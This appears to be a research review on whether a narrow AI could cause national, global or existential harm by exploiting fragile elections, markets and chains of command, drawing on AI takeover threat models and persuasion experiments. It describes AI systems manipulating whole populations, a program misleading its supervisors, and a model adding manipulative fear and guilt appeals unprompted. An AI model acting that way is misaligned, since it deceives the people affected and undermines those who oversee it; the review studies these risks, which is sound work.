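# Whether a narrow AI could cause large-scale harm by exploiting fragile collective decision-making

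## What the claim says and what would have to be true

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does tasks for which people ordinarily need intelligence, such as recognising speech, writing text or choosing the next post in a social-media feed. Researchers who discuss AI as a danger to whole societies mostly have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that would equal or surpass people at almost every mental task. A smaller group of writers suspects that a much less capable system could cause a catastrophe. Societies make decisions together through elections, markets, parliaments and chains of command, and these sometimes go badly wrong after a small disturbance. A narrow AI, which is good at one thing such as persuading people or trading shares, might cause that disturbance, and people and institutions would then do most of the damage themselves.

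The idea has taken several forms. Gizmodo's *How Much Longer Before Our First AI Catastrophe?*, from the early 2010s, describes dangers that come mostly from machinery, such as failing power grids, damaged nuclear plants and trading programs too fast for anyone to follow. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, looked instead at what people believe, and considered software that could produce the most convincing arguments for any conclusion and audience. He labelled the post speculation and expected slow progress, better defences and some decay in public reasoning, though not a massive one. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, went further and argued that AI could conceivably lead to human extinction without reaching general intelligence.

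Suppose two neighbouring states with nuclear weapons are quarrelling over a dam. The region's largest video platform ranks clips by how long people watch them, and it promotes one that seems to show soldiers flooding a village. The clip is four years old and comes from another continent, but by evening it has reached sixty million phones. Crowds surround the defence ministry, and a prime minister with an election in nine days sends troops to the border to avoid looking weak. The other government sees the troops and puts its missile units on alert. Journalists trace the clip the next morning, but by then neither leader will risk standing down first. The ranking program helped cause this crisis by estimating viewing time accurately, without any information about dams or missiles.

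### The terms

Here, narrow AI means a system that does one or a few kinds of task, such as ranking posts, trading or persuading, but does not match people across most tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, defines it slightly more strictly, as a system designed for one specific task or a few very similar ones. Its examples are ranking web search results, classifying animal species and playing chess.

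Collective decision-making covers the ways many people reach a joint outcome, including elections, markets, deliberation, bureaucracies and chains of command. Yang and Sandberg (2023), in *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, treat the capacity for it as infrastructure because responses to pandemics, war scares and climate disasters all depend on it. They describe juries, elections and markets as facing the same problem of combining information that is spread among their members. Their survey of the research also suggests that groups tend to do worse when their members' judgements are highly correlated. If so, a narrow AI could spoil a joint decision by pushing many people into the same small error, without fooling anyone very badly.

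A decision process is fragile if a small disturbance can produce a large change in outcome that nobody corrects in time. An election decided by a few hundred votes is sensitive to small disturbances, but it is not fragile in this sense if a recount reliably catches errors before anyone takes office.

A trigger is an event that starts a harmful process whose size depends mostly on how people and institutions react. Yang and Sandberg compare a society that decides badly to a tightrope walker who can fall because of a gust of wind or a shake of the body. The gust is the trigger, and the walker's poor balance is the fragility. They think giving the walker a balancing pole is more useful than trying to prevent every gust.

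If a country's politics are so unstable that any rumour would topple them, AI adds very little risk, because something else would soon have toppled them anyway. AI matters as a cause only if it makes such shocks stronger or more frequent, or if it finds the moments when the country is especially vulnerable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this added risk "marginal risk", meaning how far a model raises risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. Fragile institutions can explain why disasters happen, but blaming AI for them also requires an account of what AI adds.

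### Three sizes of harm

Writers on this subject switch freely between stolen elections and human extinction, so this report distinguishes three scales of harm. A national crisis is grave but recoverable harm to one or a few countries, such as a disputed election, a bank panic or serious unrest. A global catastrophe is harm on the order of ten million deaths or more. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects.

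There is no agreed threshold for the middle size of harm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk at roughly a tenth of the world's population, or about 800 million people today, which is some eighty times the figure used here. Estimates of "catastrophic" AI risk are therefore comparable only if they use the same definition.

The top of the scale has its own burden of proof. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that a financial collapse, a regional war or even an unprecedented global disaster does not by itself imply that everyone dies. People live in many places and in different circumstances, and some of them adapt. An argument for extinction therefore has to explain why survival and recovery would fail as well. In the invented case, the night of the missile alert is a national crisis in two countries. A nuclear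 exchange would probably be a global catastrophe. To call it existential, one would need a further argument about the survivors. (A rival picture, the accumulative hypothesis, has many smaller disruptions adding up to an existential catastrophe with no single decisive event.)

### The trouble with "narrow" in 2026

Feed-ranking and trading programs are narrow by any definition, but most persuasion experiments use general-purpose chat models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro as general-purpose systems. Based on evidence from before December 2025, it says the leading general-purpose systems match or exceed experts on standard tests in a range of professional and scientific subjects.

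Much of the current safety literature deliberately excludes narrow systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, for instance, concentrates on general-purpose AI and excludes narrow systems such as self-driving cars. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has the same focus, and it identifies the role of systems that distribute content, such as social media platforms, as a gap in the evidence on manipulation. So people who study AI catastrophe pay the least attention to the systems that fit the claim best, and the best experiments are on systems that fit it poorly.

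*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine Google DeepMind studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Each participant rated their opinion on a question of public policy, finance or health from 0 to 100. Some then chatted with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges while the model pursued a hidden goal. Others turned over cards with one-sided information instead. Everyone then gave a final opinion and had a chance to act on it, in one task by committing money. The model changed beliefs and behaviour in these settings, though unevenly.

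Gemini 3 Pro has many capabilities that played no part in those conversations. The participants received only text. In that sense the experiment isolates one capability, and it seems safe to infer that a system with no other skill would have had the same effect if it had produced the same text. Such a system is plausible, since developers already use distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions highly capable models that researchers fine-tuned in this way with as few as 1,000 examples.

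It's less clear that a truly narrow persuader could write text that good. The same report cites a study in which persuasiveness rose by about 1.8 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used in training. Akbulut and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, note that factual richness increased persuasion more than personalisation did. A system that can supply relevant facts on topics as different as pensions and vaccines needs to know a lot about the world, so persuasion may depend on broad knowledge. If so, the realistic case is a general-purpose model that an operator has confined to a single job. Experiments on chat models then support a weaker version of the claim, that one ability is enough to do the harm, whatever else the system can do. That version is still worth arguing about, because it contradicts the view that AI becomes dangerous only when it outdoes people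 at everything.

The chat experiments do not support any conclusion about feeds or trading programs. A ranking program chooses which of other people's messages a person sees, over months, rather than writing its own, and a trading program acts on prices. Even within chat, results for one model do not carry over reliably between topics or countries, which is a further reason not to apply them to feeds. Akbulut and colleagues found the model highly effective in finance and least effective in health, and 22 of 24 comparisons between India and the two Western countries showed significant differences.

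### Four steps

For a narrow system to cause a catastrophe by way of collective decisions, four things have to happen.

1. Influence on individuals: the system changes what some people believe or do. Persuasion is one way to do this, but a price on a trader's screen or a warning on an officer's console would also count.
2. Spread to a collective decision: those changes alter a joint outcome, such as a vote, a market price or an order to mobilise.
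3. Failure of correction: courts, recounts, trading halts, rival newspapers or a sceptical general do not reverse the outcome in time.
4. Harm on a large scale: the uncorrected decision leads to damage of the size the claim asserts.

The claim requires all four conditions to hold, and each needs its own evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki, who break the path to catastrophe into a similar chain, write that "Evidence supporting one step does not automatically support the entire pathway." An experiment may show that a chatbot moves opinions by several points, but this may not change an election's result if the race isn't close or if two campaigns use similar chatbots whose effects cancel out. A false story may move a market that recovers by the afternoon. A bad decision may stand for years without killing anyone. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that their work on one-to-one conversations only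 partly addresses manipulation of groups or whole societies.

A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. The probability of the whole chain is

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

where each p is the probability of a step given that the earlier ones have happened. Take some made-up values: 0.9 for influence, 0.3 for spread, 0.2 for failed correction and 0.05 for large-scale harm. The product is 0.0027, or 27 in 10,000. Now suppose that brilliant new experiments make influence on individuals a certainty. The product rises to 30 in 10,000. Almost all the uncertainty sits in the later steps, and a hundred more persuasion studies would barely touch it.

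Estimating the probability of each step separately, under ordinary conditions, and multiplying the results would understate the risk, because the steps are not independent. A public that trusts no newspaper will pass on a false story more readily and will also ignore the retraction, so spread and failed correction tend to occur together.

### Who or what means the harm

The same chain can start in three ways. In misuse, a person wants the harm, or wants something that brings it about, and uses the system as a tool. Kokotajlo's persuasion software fits here, since somebody has to type in the conclusion. In autonomous action, the system's own objective leads it to influence people's decisions although no person asked for that. An example would be a program that misleads its supervisors because doing so helps it finish a task. In unintended harm, neither a person nor a system is trying to influence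 the decision. *Reply to Cheong and Jones* (Bak-Coleman and Bergstrom, 2021) gives a possible example. Companies built current information technology largely to keep people engaged online, and the paper describes the result as an impediment to rational democratic action.

Other writers classify AI risks differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts them into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, while *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) distinguishes intentional, structural, accidental and internal causes. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which surveys such schemes, finds the categories fairly subjective. It also describes an earlier scheme that gives narrow AI its own level and allows for catastrophes not caused by any agent.

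Some cases can be hard to classify. In one arm of their experiment, Akbulut and colleagues gave the model a hidden goal and told it not to deceive, but did not ask it to manipulate. In the public-policy conversations, 8.8% of its replies still contained manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, compared with 30.3% when it was instructed to use them. Some of the means therefore came from the model, although people had set the goal. A feed that promotes angry posts also has an objective, but the harm it does to an election is unintended, because it would promote calm posts if they held attention just as well, regardless of the effect on the election. A system that looked for another way to move the election when its first method stopped working would be acting autonomously.

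The three routes require different levels of capability from the AI. Autonomous manipulation of a government seems to require planning and a fair understanding of people, so a system that could do it may not count as narrow. In misuse, a person can do the planning. Unintended harm requires wide deployment but no planning, and Sienicki and Sienicki accept that limited systems can become hard to control when they operate at sufficient scale or connect to consequential decisions. The claim is therefore most plausible when people misuse narrow systems or overlook what those systems do.

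### Which evidence bears on which step

Persuasion experiments measure only influence on individuals. Mathematical models and laboratory groups provide evidence on spread, though the groups are far simpler than an electorate. Simulated crises, in which people or language models play out a confrontation, provide evidence on spread within a small circle of decision-makers and, to a lesser degree, on correction. Studies of deployed feeds and influence campaigns cover influence and spread in real life, where AI's contribution is hardest to isolate. Reports on market crashes, bank runs and false nuclear alarms are the best source on correction because they record what stopped events from getting worse, or failed to, but many involve simple automation or no AI at all. There is no direct evidence for harm on the scale of a global catastrophe, because no AI system has yet caused one, so the case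 for it rests on theory and on comparisons with things such as pathogens that have killed on that scale.

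## Arguments that general intelligence is not needed

Some writers who make this case ask which single ability would be enough for an AI to overpower everyone. Others argue that society is becoming so fragile that a limited AI could bring it down. Nearly all of them discuss hypothetical systems, so they can give reasons to think a catastrophe is possible but can say very little about how likely it is.

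### Prepotent AI

Critch and Krueger wanted to discuss extinction without relying on superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had defined as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. They thought a machine could lack some of those talents and still be deadly, so they defined the danger by its effects. They call an AI system "prepotent" if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and the people alive at the time could not stop or reverse the change, even if they all suddenly agreed to try. Redirecting the change does not count as stopping it.

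"AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" calls an AI system "prepotent" if deploying it would transform the world at least as much as humanity has, and humanity could not stop it. The paper counts any collection of one or more automated decision-making units as a system, whether or not the units cooperate. A thousand competing trading programs, none of them clever, could therefore be prepotent together, at least in principle.

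Critch and Krueger name three abilities that might each be enough to pose an existential risk, without the rest of what Bostrom's definition requires. They call these "minimum viable existential risks". An AI with technological autonomy could outdo the world's top scientists, engineers and industry professionals combined at new research. One with replication speed could copy itself and use up the Earth's resources too quickly for anyone to intervene, just as a virus can destroy a much larger organism. One with social acumen could manipulate whole nations into giving up control of their resources, suddenly or gradually.

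Technological autonomy hardly counts as narrow, since a machine that outdid every laboratory on Earth would have to be good at thousands of different things. Fast replication could be narrow, but it would bypass collective decisions by using up resources before anyone could vote. Social acumen is therefore the ability that matters for fragile institutions.

Even there, the second condition fits awkwardly. When a decision process is fragile, people typically could stop the damage if they agreed to, but they don't agree. A machine that did harm only by keeping people divided would not be prepotent, because they could stop it if they all agreed to. Critch and Krueger mention something similar, "extinctive" AI, a subclass of prepotent systems that would lead humanity to extinction even though people could have prevented it at every point along the way. They say this may be very important but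 don't explore it further.

The paper also contains a "human fragility argument", which is about human bodies. People need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food, and temperatures and radiation levels within a small range, while engineers can already build machines that work under the ocean or on Mars. Most ways the Earth could change would violate at least one of those needs, so an unstoppable transformation that nobody had taken care to make safe would probably kill everyone. This supports the last of the four steps, large-scale harm, but only for systems that are already prepotent. It does not show that parliaments or markets are easy to disrupt.

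Critch and Krueger also stated that the AI systems of 2020 posed no existential risk, because their capabilities and scope of application were too limited. Citing the paper as a warning that the recommendation software of its day could have ended humanity would therefore misrepresent it. Their assessment is now six years old, so it is weak evidence about current systems.

### What a demagogue shows about a machine

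The evidence that social acumen could be enough to cause large-scale harm is a single historical case. Critch and Krueger say that one man's "highly influential natural language outputs" did much to precipitate the Holocaust at a time of geopolitical unrest. They offer the case only to show that such harm is possible in principle, which it does to a degree. Hitler's speeches helped bring about the murder of about six million Jews and a war that killed tens of millions of people, a global catastrophe by any definition used here.

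But Hitler depended heavily on the German state and its troubles. In the election of May 1928 his party won 2.6% of the vote, though he was already a practised speaker with much the same message. In July 1932, after the economy had collapsed, it won about 37%. His audience's circumstances had changed far more than he had. The party still had no majority, and in November its share fell to about 33%. He became chancellor in January 1933 because conservative politicians persuaded President Hindenburg that they could control him. Earlier governments had often ruled by emergency decree, and he used the same power to jail his opponents. The killing required police, soldiers, railways and a civil service, most of which existed before he took office and kept working for him afterwards.

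It's also misleading to reduce Hitler to his language outputs. He made deals with rivals, chose subordinates and decided when to wait, and a text generator does none of this. A person using the generator could do these things, but then the danger comes from misuse and the human supplies the general intelligence. Hitler's success also doesn't show how often persuasion on this scale works, because interwar Europe had many demagogues and most of them failed.

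Hitler also did not meet the condition of being unstoppable. Foreign armies stopped him, and Germans could have done so earlier if enough of them had agreed to. A manipulator's power depends on other people's obedience, so manipulators would lose it if everyone agreed to stop them, as Critch and Krueger's condition stipulates. To become prepotent, a persuasive machine would have to use people's obedience to gain power that doesn't depend on it, such as direct control of automated factories or weapons.

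Hitler's case still shows that influence on individuals can lead to mass death when the state is already in trouble and nobody corrects the outcome in time. But the argument assumes that a machine could have such influence, and the case doesn't show how much of the spread and the failed correction would have happened with a less gifted speaker. Unlike Hitler, a machine could talk to millions of people separately and tell each of them something different. Experiments would be needed to find out whether this advantage makes up for having no party and no army.

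### Persuasion as a weapon and as a reason to stop listening

In *Persuasion Tools: AI takeover without AGI or agency?*, Kokotajlo forecast a decay in public reasoning that falls well short of a takeover. An early version of the post opens with a more alarming passage from the writer Wei Dai, who thought that once persuasion tools existed, people could hardly join a discussion without risking that somebody would hijack their values.

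Kokotajlo also suggests that most people may already live in such a world. Taking an argument at face value would be a security vulnerability for them, so they would sensibly dismiss clever arguments and look at who is making them.

People who protect themselves from manipulation by ignoring arguments are harder to fool, but they are also harder to correct, because a newspaper's retraction and a court's reasoning are arguments too. Persuasion tools might therefore make people harder to correct even where they fail to persuade anyone. For example, a campaign that flooded a country with bad arguments could change almost no votes but still cause the public to stop believing the electoral commission.

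Rival campaigns with similar tools may cancel each other out, which is a good reply to the worry that narrow AI could sway individuals. It doesn't help much with the worry that groups would fail to correct their mistakes, because two competing persuasive systems could exhaust people's patience faster than one. Kokotajlo's argument assumes the influence on individuals and gives some reason to expect failures of correction, but the harm he predicts is far below a global catastrophe.

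### Erosion first, then a shock

A healthy state could probably withstand any machine described so far, but Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that the state may no longer be healthy when it faces one. On the "decisive" hypothesis, which she regards as the conventional view, a superintelligent machine causes an abrupt catastrophe. On her "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

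In this mechanism, different AI systems do limited damage in different areas, such as labour markets, public debate and computer security. The damage spreads only along certain connections, because no single system reaches everything. Disruptions from separate sources then combine and amplify each other. As they accumulate, society becomes less able to correct itself, so each new disruption is more likely to worsen the existing ones.

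Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Fabricated video and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and mass surveillance has become routine in democracies. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Markets crash, people riot, and years of growing distrust hinder every attempt to restore order. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

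She presents this as a thought experiment, but it is a flawed illustration of her hypothesis. The paper says that a fragile world could fall to "a modest perturbation", but the scenario includes a blackout across three continents, which is not modest, and private laboratories that use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. These events would also seriously threaten a society with excellent news media and satisfied voters. A scenario with a small final perturbation would have tested the idea better.

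Much depends on whether the damage really does accumulate. Kasirzadeh compares it to greenhouse gases, where each emission is minor and the total is not. Carbon dioxide behaves like that because much of it stays in the air for centuries. Institutions can repair themselves. A toy model makes the difference plain. Let R be a society's resilience, d the amount that AI-related damage removes each year, and r the amount that repair puts back:

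R(next year) = R(this year) − d + r

Suppose a society starts at 100 and collapse becomes possible at 40. If yearly damage (d) is 10 and yearly recovery (r) is 8, the society reaches 40 in thirty years. If r is 10, it never reaches 40, however long the damage continues. A small difference between the two rates therefore determines whether collapse becomes possible. Kasirzadeh's diagram allows for temporary recoveries along a worsening trend, but she does not estimate either rate, and she leaves simulation and monitoring to future work.

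She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without the species dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and points to COVID-19, which began in one region and quickly disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast trouble can spread, but not that recovery fails. If anything, it is an example of a global shock from which most institutions recovered. Sienicki and Sienicki make the general point that even a prolonged disruption is not evidence of a permanent one.

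The accumulative hypothesis is therefore an argument about how harms spread and go uncorrected. Kasirzadeh relies largely on other research for claims about the influence of individual AI systems, and she assumes that the final collapse would be unrecoverable. She also allows a weaker reading, in which the result is a catastrophe but not an existential one. That version is easier to defend and nearly as important in practice. The AI assistants and agents in her 2040 scenario are not superintelligent, but they are hardly narrow either.

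### A polycrisis

Bales (2025) develops a related idea in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* and breaks it into three claims. HARMS is the claim that AI will cause harm in several distinct ways, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and unemployment. INTERACTION is the claim that these harms together will be much worse than the sum of their separate effects. CATASTROPHE is the claim that the total harm will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe.

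Bales explicitly assumes that power stays divided among many people and institutions, with no single actor dominating the world, that change comes slowly enough for people to engage with it, and that no AI agent has insatiable goals that would lead it to conquer the planet, for example to make more paperclips. These assumptions exclude the standard takeover stories, which makes his model relevant here. But he also assumes that AI will soon perform an increasing range of tasks, many of them as well as people or better, and that it will occupy a central place in the economy. His argument therefore doesn't require a scheming superintelligence, but it does require AI that is much more capable than a program that ranks posts.

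Interaction between harms is central to the model. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the expected total of several losses always equals the sum of the expected losses, even if the losses tend to occur together. Coincidence alone makes very bad years more common but doesn't raise the average. The total exceeds what separate estimates would suggest only if one harm makes another bigger. Suppose a blackout would cause 10 units of loss by itself and a wave of disinformation would cause 5. If the disinformation leads people to distrust emergency broadcasts, and the blackout then causes 25 units of loss, the total is 30 instead of the 15 suggested by the separate estimates.

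Bales gives a general reason to expect this. Some harms damage the capacity to deal with any harm. He describes four ways it could happen:

- Unemployment and inequality breed unrest, which weakens the state.
- One emergency after another uses up money, staff and patience, as COVID-19 left British hospitals with little to spare.
- Rich people can buy their way out of the consequences, so those with the most power to act have the least reason to.
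- Disinformation and rapid change make it hard for people to agree on what is wrong.

Correction can fail in each of these ways, and together they are this literature's best explanation of why it might fail in many places at once.

There is little evidence of large harms so far. Bales says that disinformation campaigns have plausibly had little impact on election outcomes up to now. To illustrate what a cyberattack can cost, he cites WannaCry, which cost Britain's health service £92 million, a painful sum but nowhere near a national crisis. Interactions between harms can also reduce the overall damage. Bales acknowledges that a dramatic accident might frighten governments into regulation that prevents several other harms, but he deliberately leaves such cases out because he wants to know how things could go badly wrong. This is reasonable for a threat model, but it means that his analysis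 can't be used to estimate how likely these harms are.

At the CATASTROPHE stage, the model moves away from narrow AI, and Bales openly drops his opening assumptions. He describes three routes to existential disaster: a few people or states gain extreme power, humanity gradually hands over control to competing AI systems, or power-seeking AI takes over a society too weakened to resist. In all three, AI systems run armies, economies or governments. He mentions the route that would best suit a narrow system only in a footnote, without developing it: a society with less capacity would be more vulnerable to other dangers, such as pandemics and nuclear war.

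### Fragile systems

Kasirzadeh and Bales both blame AI for weakening society. Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, thinks that technology in general may be enough to do this. He builds on Bostrom's comparison of inventing to drawing balls from an urn, which may contain a black ball that destroys whoever draws it. Manheim adds that even without a black ball, harmless inventions may accumulate until society is so interdependent that it eventually collapses. His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing indefinitely, the probability of a shock big enough to cause complete collapse approaches certainty.

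His simplest model is a system that works only if every one of its N parts works. If part i fails with probability Fᵢ, and the parts fail independently, the chance that the whole system fails is

1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)…(1 − F_N)

If a system needs all its parts to work, and each part independently fails 1% of the time, the system fails about 3% of the time with three parts and about 63% of the time with a hundred. Manheim gives the example of a farm, which once needed only a family, a blacksmith and some draft animals, and neighbours could lend a horse. A modern farm may depend on satellites, chip factories and remote servers, and a server failure can affect every farm on the same day. Such dependence can also go unnoticed. In 2011, carmakers who had tried to protect their supply chains discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from one factory, which a tsunami in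 Japan had shut down.

Fragile systems go unfixed partly because a firm can lose no more than its own existence, so it has no financial reason to insure against the losses its failure would impose on others. Resilience is a public good, and Manheim expects people to underinvest in it as they do in other public goods. Moderate investment can even backfire by making failures so rare that nobody notices the danger while the system grows more complex.

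He says the argument depends on three assumptions: at least one critical system keeps trading resilience for efficiency, growth does not produce such abundance that robustness becomes cheap, and weaknesses remain hard to find. He adds that a large-scale collapse also requires that people cannot go back to simpler systems, that failures are rare enough for complexity to grow faster than repairs can keep up, and that failures either trigger one another or share a common cause. Modern computer networks are an apparent counterexample, since they have a huge number of parts but are not fragile, because engineers designed them to tolerate faults. He replies that they tolerate only the faults that engineers expected.

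The argument concerns machinery and supply chains more than elections or cabinets, and the formula can mislead if applied carelessly to them. Many collective decisions have the opposite structure. For example, a false alarm of an attack might have to get past three officers, any one of whom can stop it. If each officer believes one false alarm in ten, and they judge independently, all three believe only one in a thousand, so adding people makes this process safer. But if all three repeat the verdict of a single warning program that is wrong one time in ten, the chance that a false alarm gets past them rises to one in ten.

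A narrow AI system can weaken a decision process without being persuasive or powerful, if it becomes the common source on which supposedly independent checks rely. This seems to me the most useful point to take from Manheim, although he doesn't put it this way. He does say that human flexibility partly makes up for fragile technology, and that automation is steadily removing the humans. His argument gives reasons to expect that failures will spread and go uncorrected, but it doesn't address influence on individuals. Complete collapse would involve large-scale harm, but he has not yet shown that any real system is heading that way.

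### Normal accidents and high reliability

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however careful their operators are. These systems are both complex, so that parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so that trouble in one part reaches the next before anyone can step in. Critch and Krueger infer that if AI turns the whole world into such a system, people should expect catastrophic failures by default.

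Researchers on high-reliability organisations were more hopeful about the same sort of hazard. They found that well-managed hazardous operations can run for decades without an incident. Critch and Krueger present both views without choosing between them, and ask whether anyone could maintain such a record with prepotent AI indefinitely.

Decades without a disaster are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. Fifty such years are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a yearly risk of almost 6%, or about one disaster every seventeen years on average. That risk may be tolerable for an accident at a single plant, but not for a nuclear war. But Perrow's theory is hard to refute, because any system that hasn't failed could still fail later.

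The two views may conflict less than they seem to when applied to collective decisions. An election is complex but loosely coupled, because weeks or months usually pass between the vote and the handover of power, which leaves time for recounts and lawsuits. Automated markets and nuclear alerts can leave minutes or less to correct an error, as the stock-market crash of May 2010 showed for trading programs. Perrow's theory gives much more reason to worry about a bad signal in a command post than about a false story in an election campaign, unless the story breaks on the last day.

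High reliability theory offers only limited reassurance, because an electorate is not an organisation like a missile command, which can train, rehearse and maintain a chain of responsibility. Sienicki and Sienicki add that anyone who applies Perrow's theory to a particular AI deployment has to identify the interactions that would cause trouble, and that divided responsibility can support good checks as well as leave gaps. Both theories concern how errors are corrected and don't specify how persuasive or capable an AI system must be, so they apply to narrow systems at least as well as to general ones.

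### Will institutions adapt in time?

The most general objection to these arguments is that societies have absorbed powerful technologies before. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed the world but still count as "normal" in their sense. They expect AI's effects to arrive slowly and institutions to adapt. The central distinction, according to the notice for a 2025 talk on *AI as Normal Technology*, is between AI methods, the applications people build with them, and the adoption of those applications. Each stage takes time. In his slides, Narayanan stresses the big gap between models and products, and points out that evaluating a model doesn't show whether a product is useful. On this view, a chatbot that changes minds in a laboratory would still need much more development before it could be used for effective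 propaganda.

The slow adoption of new technology is a strong reason to doubt that a newly invented AI persuader will topple governments next year. The argument is much weaker against feed-ranking and trading programs, the systems that fit the claim best, because they spread through society years ago and their operators can change them for everyone at once.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that they move too quickly from gradual impacts to continuity with past technologies, and from there to normality, because the impacts may be gradual only at first. The paper still accepts that they are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035, so the disagreement is partly about how far ahead to look.

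Slowness isn't an objection to Kasirzadeh's argument, because the catastrophe she describes is meant to be slow. The dispute depends on the two rates in the toy model, damage and repair. Critch and Krueger offer an example for each side. Scientists discovered in 1973 that certain gases damage the ozone layer, and by 1987 governments had agreed in the Montreal Protocol to ban their production. In the First World War, by contrast, armies' tactics lagged behind the weapons, and they sent men against machine guns.

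Sienicki and Sienicki reach a similar place by a different route. They agree that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy developed effective standards, and conclude that adaptation is possible, though not that it will be adequate in any particular case. They express the problem as a gap,

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

where C_AI stands for what AI systems can do that has consequences, and C_control for people's combined ability to understand, limit and interrupt it. Institutions can improve every year while the gap widens, if the systems improve faster. The reverse also holds, and a narrowing gap is no guarantee of safety if the safeguards were poor to begin with. There is no agreed unit for either quantity, as they say themselves, so the formula only tells people what to compare.

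### Disruption and extinction

Sienicki and Sienicki agree with the writers above that a limited system can create serious risks, but they deny that this shows current or moderately capable systems could cause an existential outcome. They distinguish three outcomes that discussions of AI risk often treat as one: the death of every human, a collapse from which civilisation cannot recover, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. The last could happen gradually, while people live in material comfort. Arguing for each outcome requires explaining why people could not survive, rebuild or regain control, respectively.

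None of the arguments reviewed here establishes that a narrow AI could cause irreversible harm. Critch and Krueger explain why an unstoppable transformation would be deadly, but not how a narrow system could become unstoppable by manipulating people. Kasirzadeh assumes that the collapse is irreversible, and Bales's worst outcomes depend on much more capable AI.

A global catastrophe is a lower bar, and a narrow system would not have to supply the means of destruction. Nuclear weapons already exist, and the people with the authority to use them make decisions under time pressure, relying on what they see on their screens and hear from their advisers. Explaining how large-scale harm could happen therefore requires no further theory about AI. The open questions are whether a narrow system can change what those people believe or do, and whether anyone would catch the mistake.

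## Experiments on how far AI can change individual minds

Influence on individuals is the easiest of the four steps to test, and since 2024 researchers have tested it on more than 100,000 people. Nearly all of the researchers told general-purpose chatbots to argue for one side of a question. Nobody is harmed in these experiments, and the usual result is a changed answer on a questionnaire or a donation of a few pence.

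### How a persuasion experiment works

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot can win support for a higher minimum wage. They ask 2,000 people to rate their agreement from 0 to 100. A computer then picks half of them at random to discuss wages with a chatbot that favours the increase. The other half, the control group, chat with it about gardening. Everybody rates the policy again, and the persuasion effect is

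effect = average final rating (wages) − average final rating (gardening)

If the two groups average 58 and 48, the effect is 10 percentage points. The conversations were assigned at random, so groups this large should otherwise be similar. The control group matters because people's answers change anyway, for instance when a strike makes the news that afternoon. Researchers ask the same questions again weeks or months later to find out whether the effect lasts.

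An average change of 10 points could come from everyone moving a little or from a few people changing their minds completely. It also doesn't mean that 10% of people would vote differently, since someone whose support rises from 20 to 30 still opposes the policy.

### How large the effects are

The largest of these projects, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), involved 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The average effect was 9.4 points, and 15.2 points among people who had disagreed at the start. People who talked with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved 41% further than people who only read a 200-word message it had written.

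Changing voters' minds may be easier on policy questions than on candidates, because many voters have already made up their minds about candidates. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, therefore ran experiments around the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, as well as a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. A chatbot argued for one of the two leading candidates, or for one side of the ballot measure, over three to five rounds of conversation. Lin and colleagues report larger shifts in candidate preference than researchers typically find for video adverts.

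AI has not always done better in such comparisons. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of Anthropic's Claude with videos in experiments with 10,417 people. In the first, a chatbot and a three-minute film of a teacher each raised support for cheaper college tuition for undocumented immigrants by about 13 points. In the second, the chatbot was no more persuasive than real campaign adverts lasting 30 to 60 seconds. By contrast, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that seven newer models were more persuasive than standard campaign adverts on two issues. Better models may explain the difference, although the issues and instructions also differed.

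Skilled people are a harder test for AI than a film, because they can respond to the person they are trying to persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with ordinary members of the public and with people who persuade for sport or for a living. Participants did not know whether their partner was a human or an AI. Ordinary members of the public moved opinions by 4.7 points, and the winners of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants moved them by 7.2. The team also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues and paid them for about eight hours of preparation. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved them by about 13.

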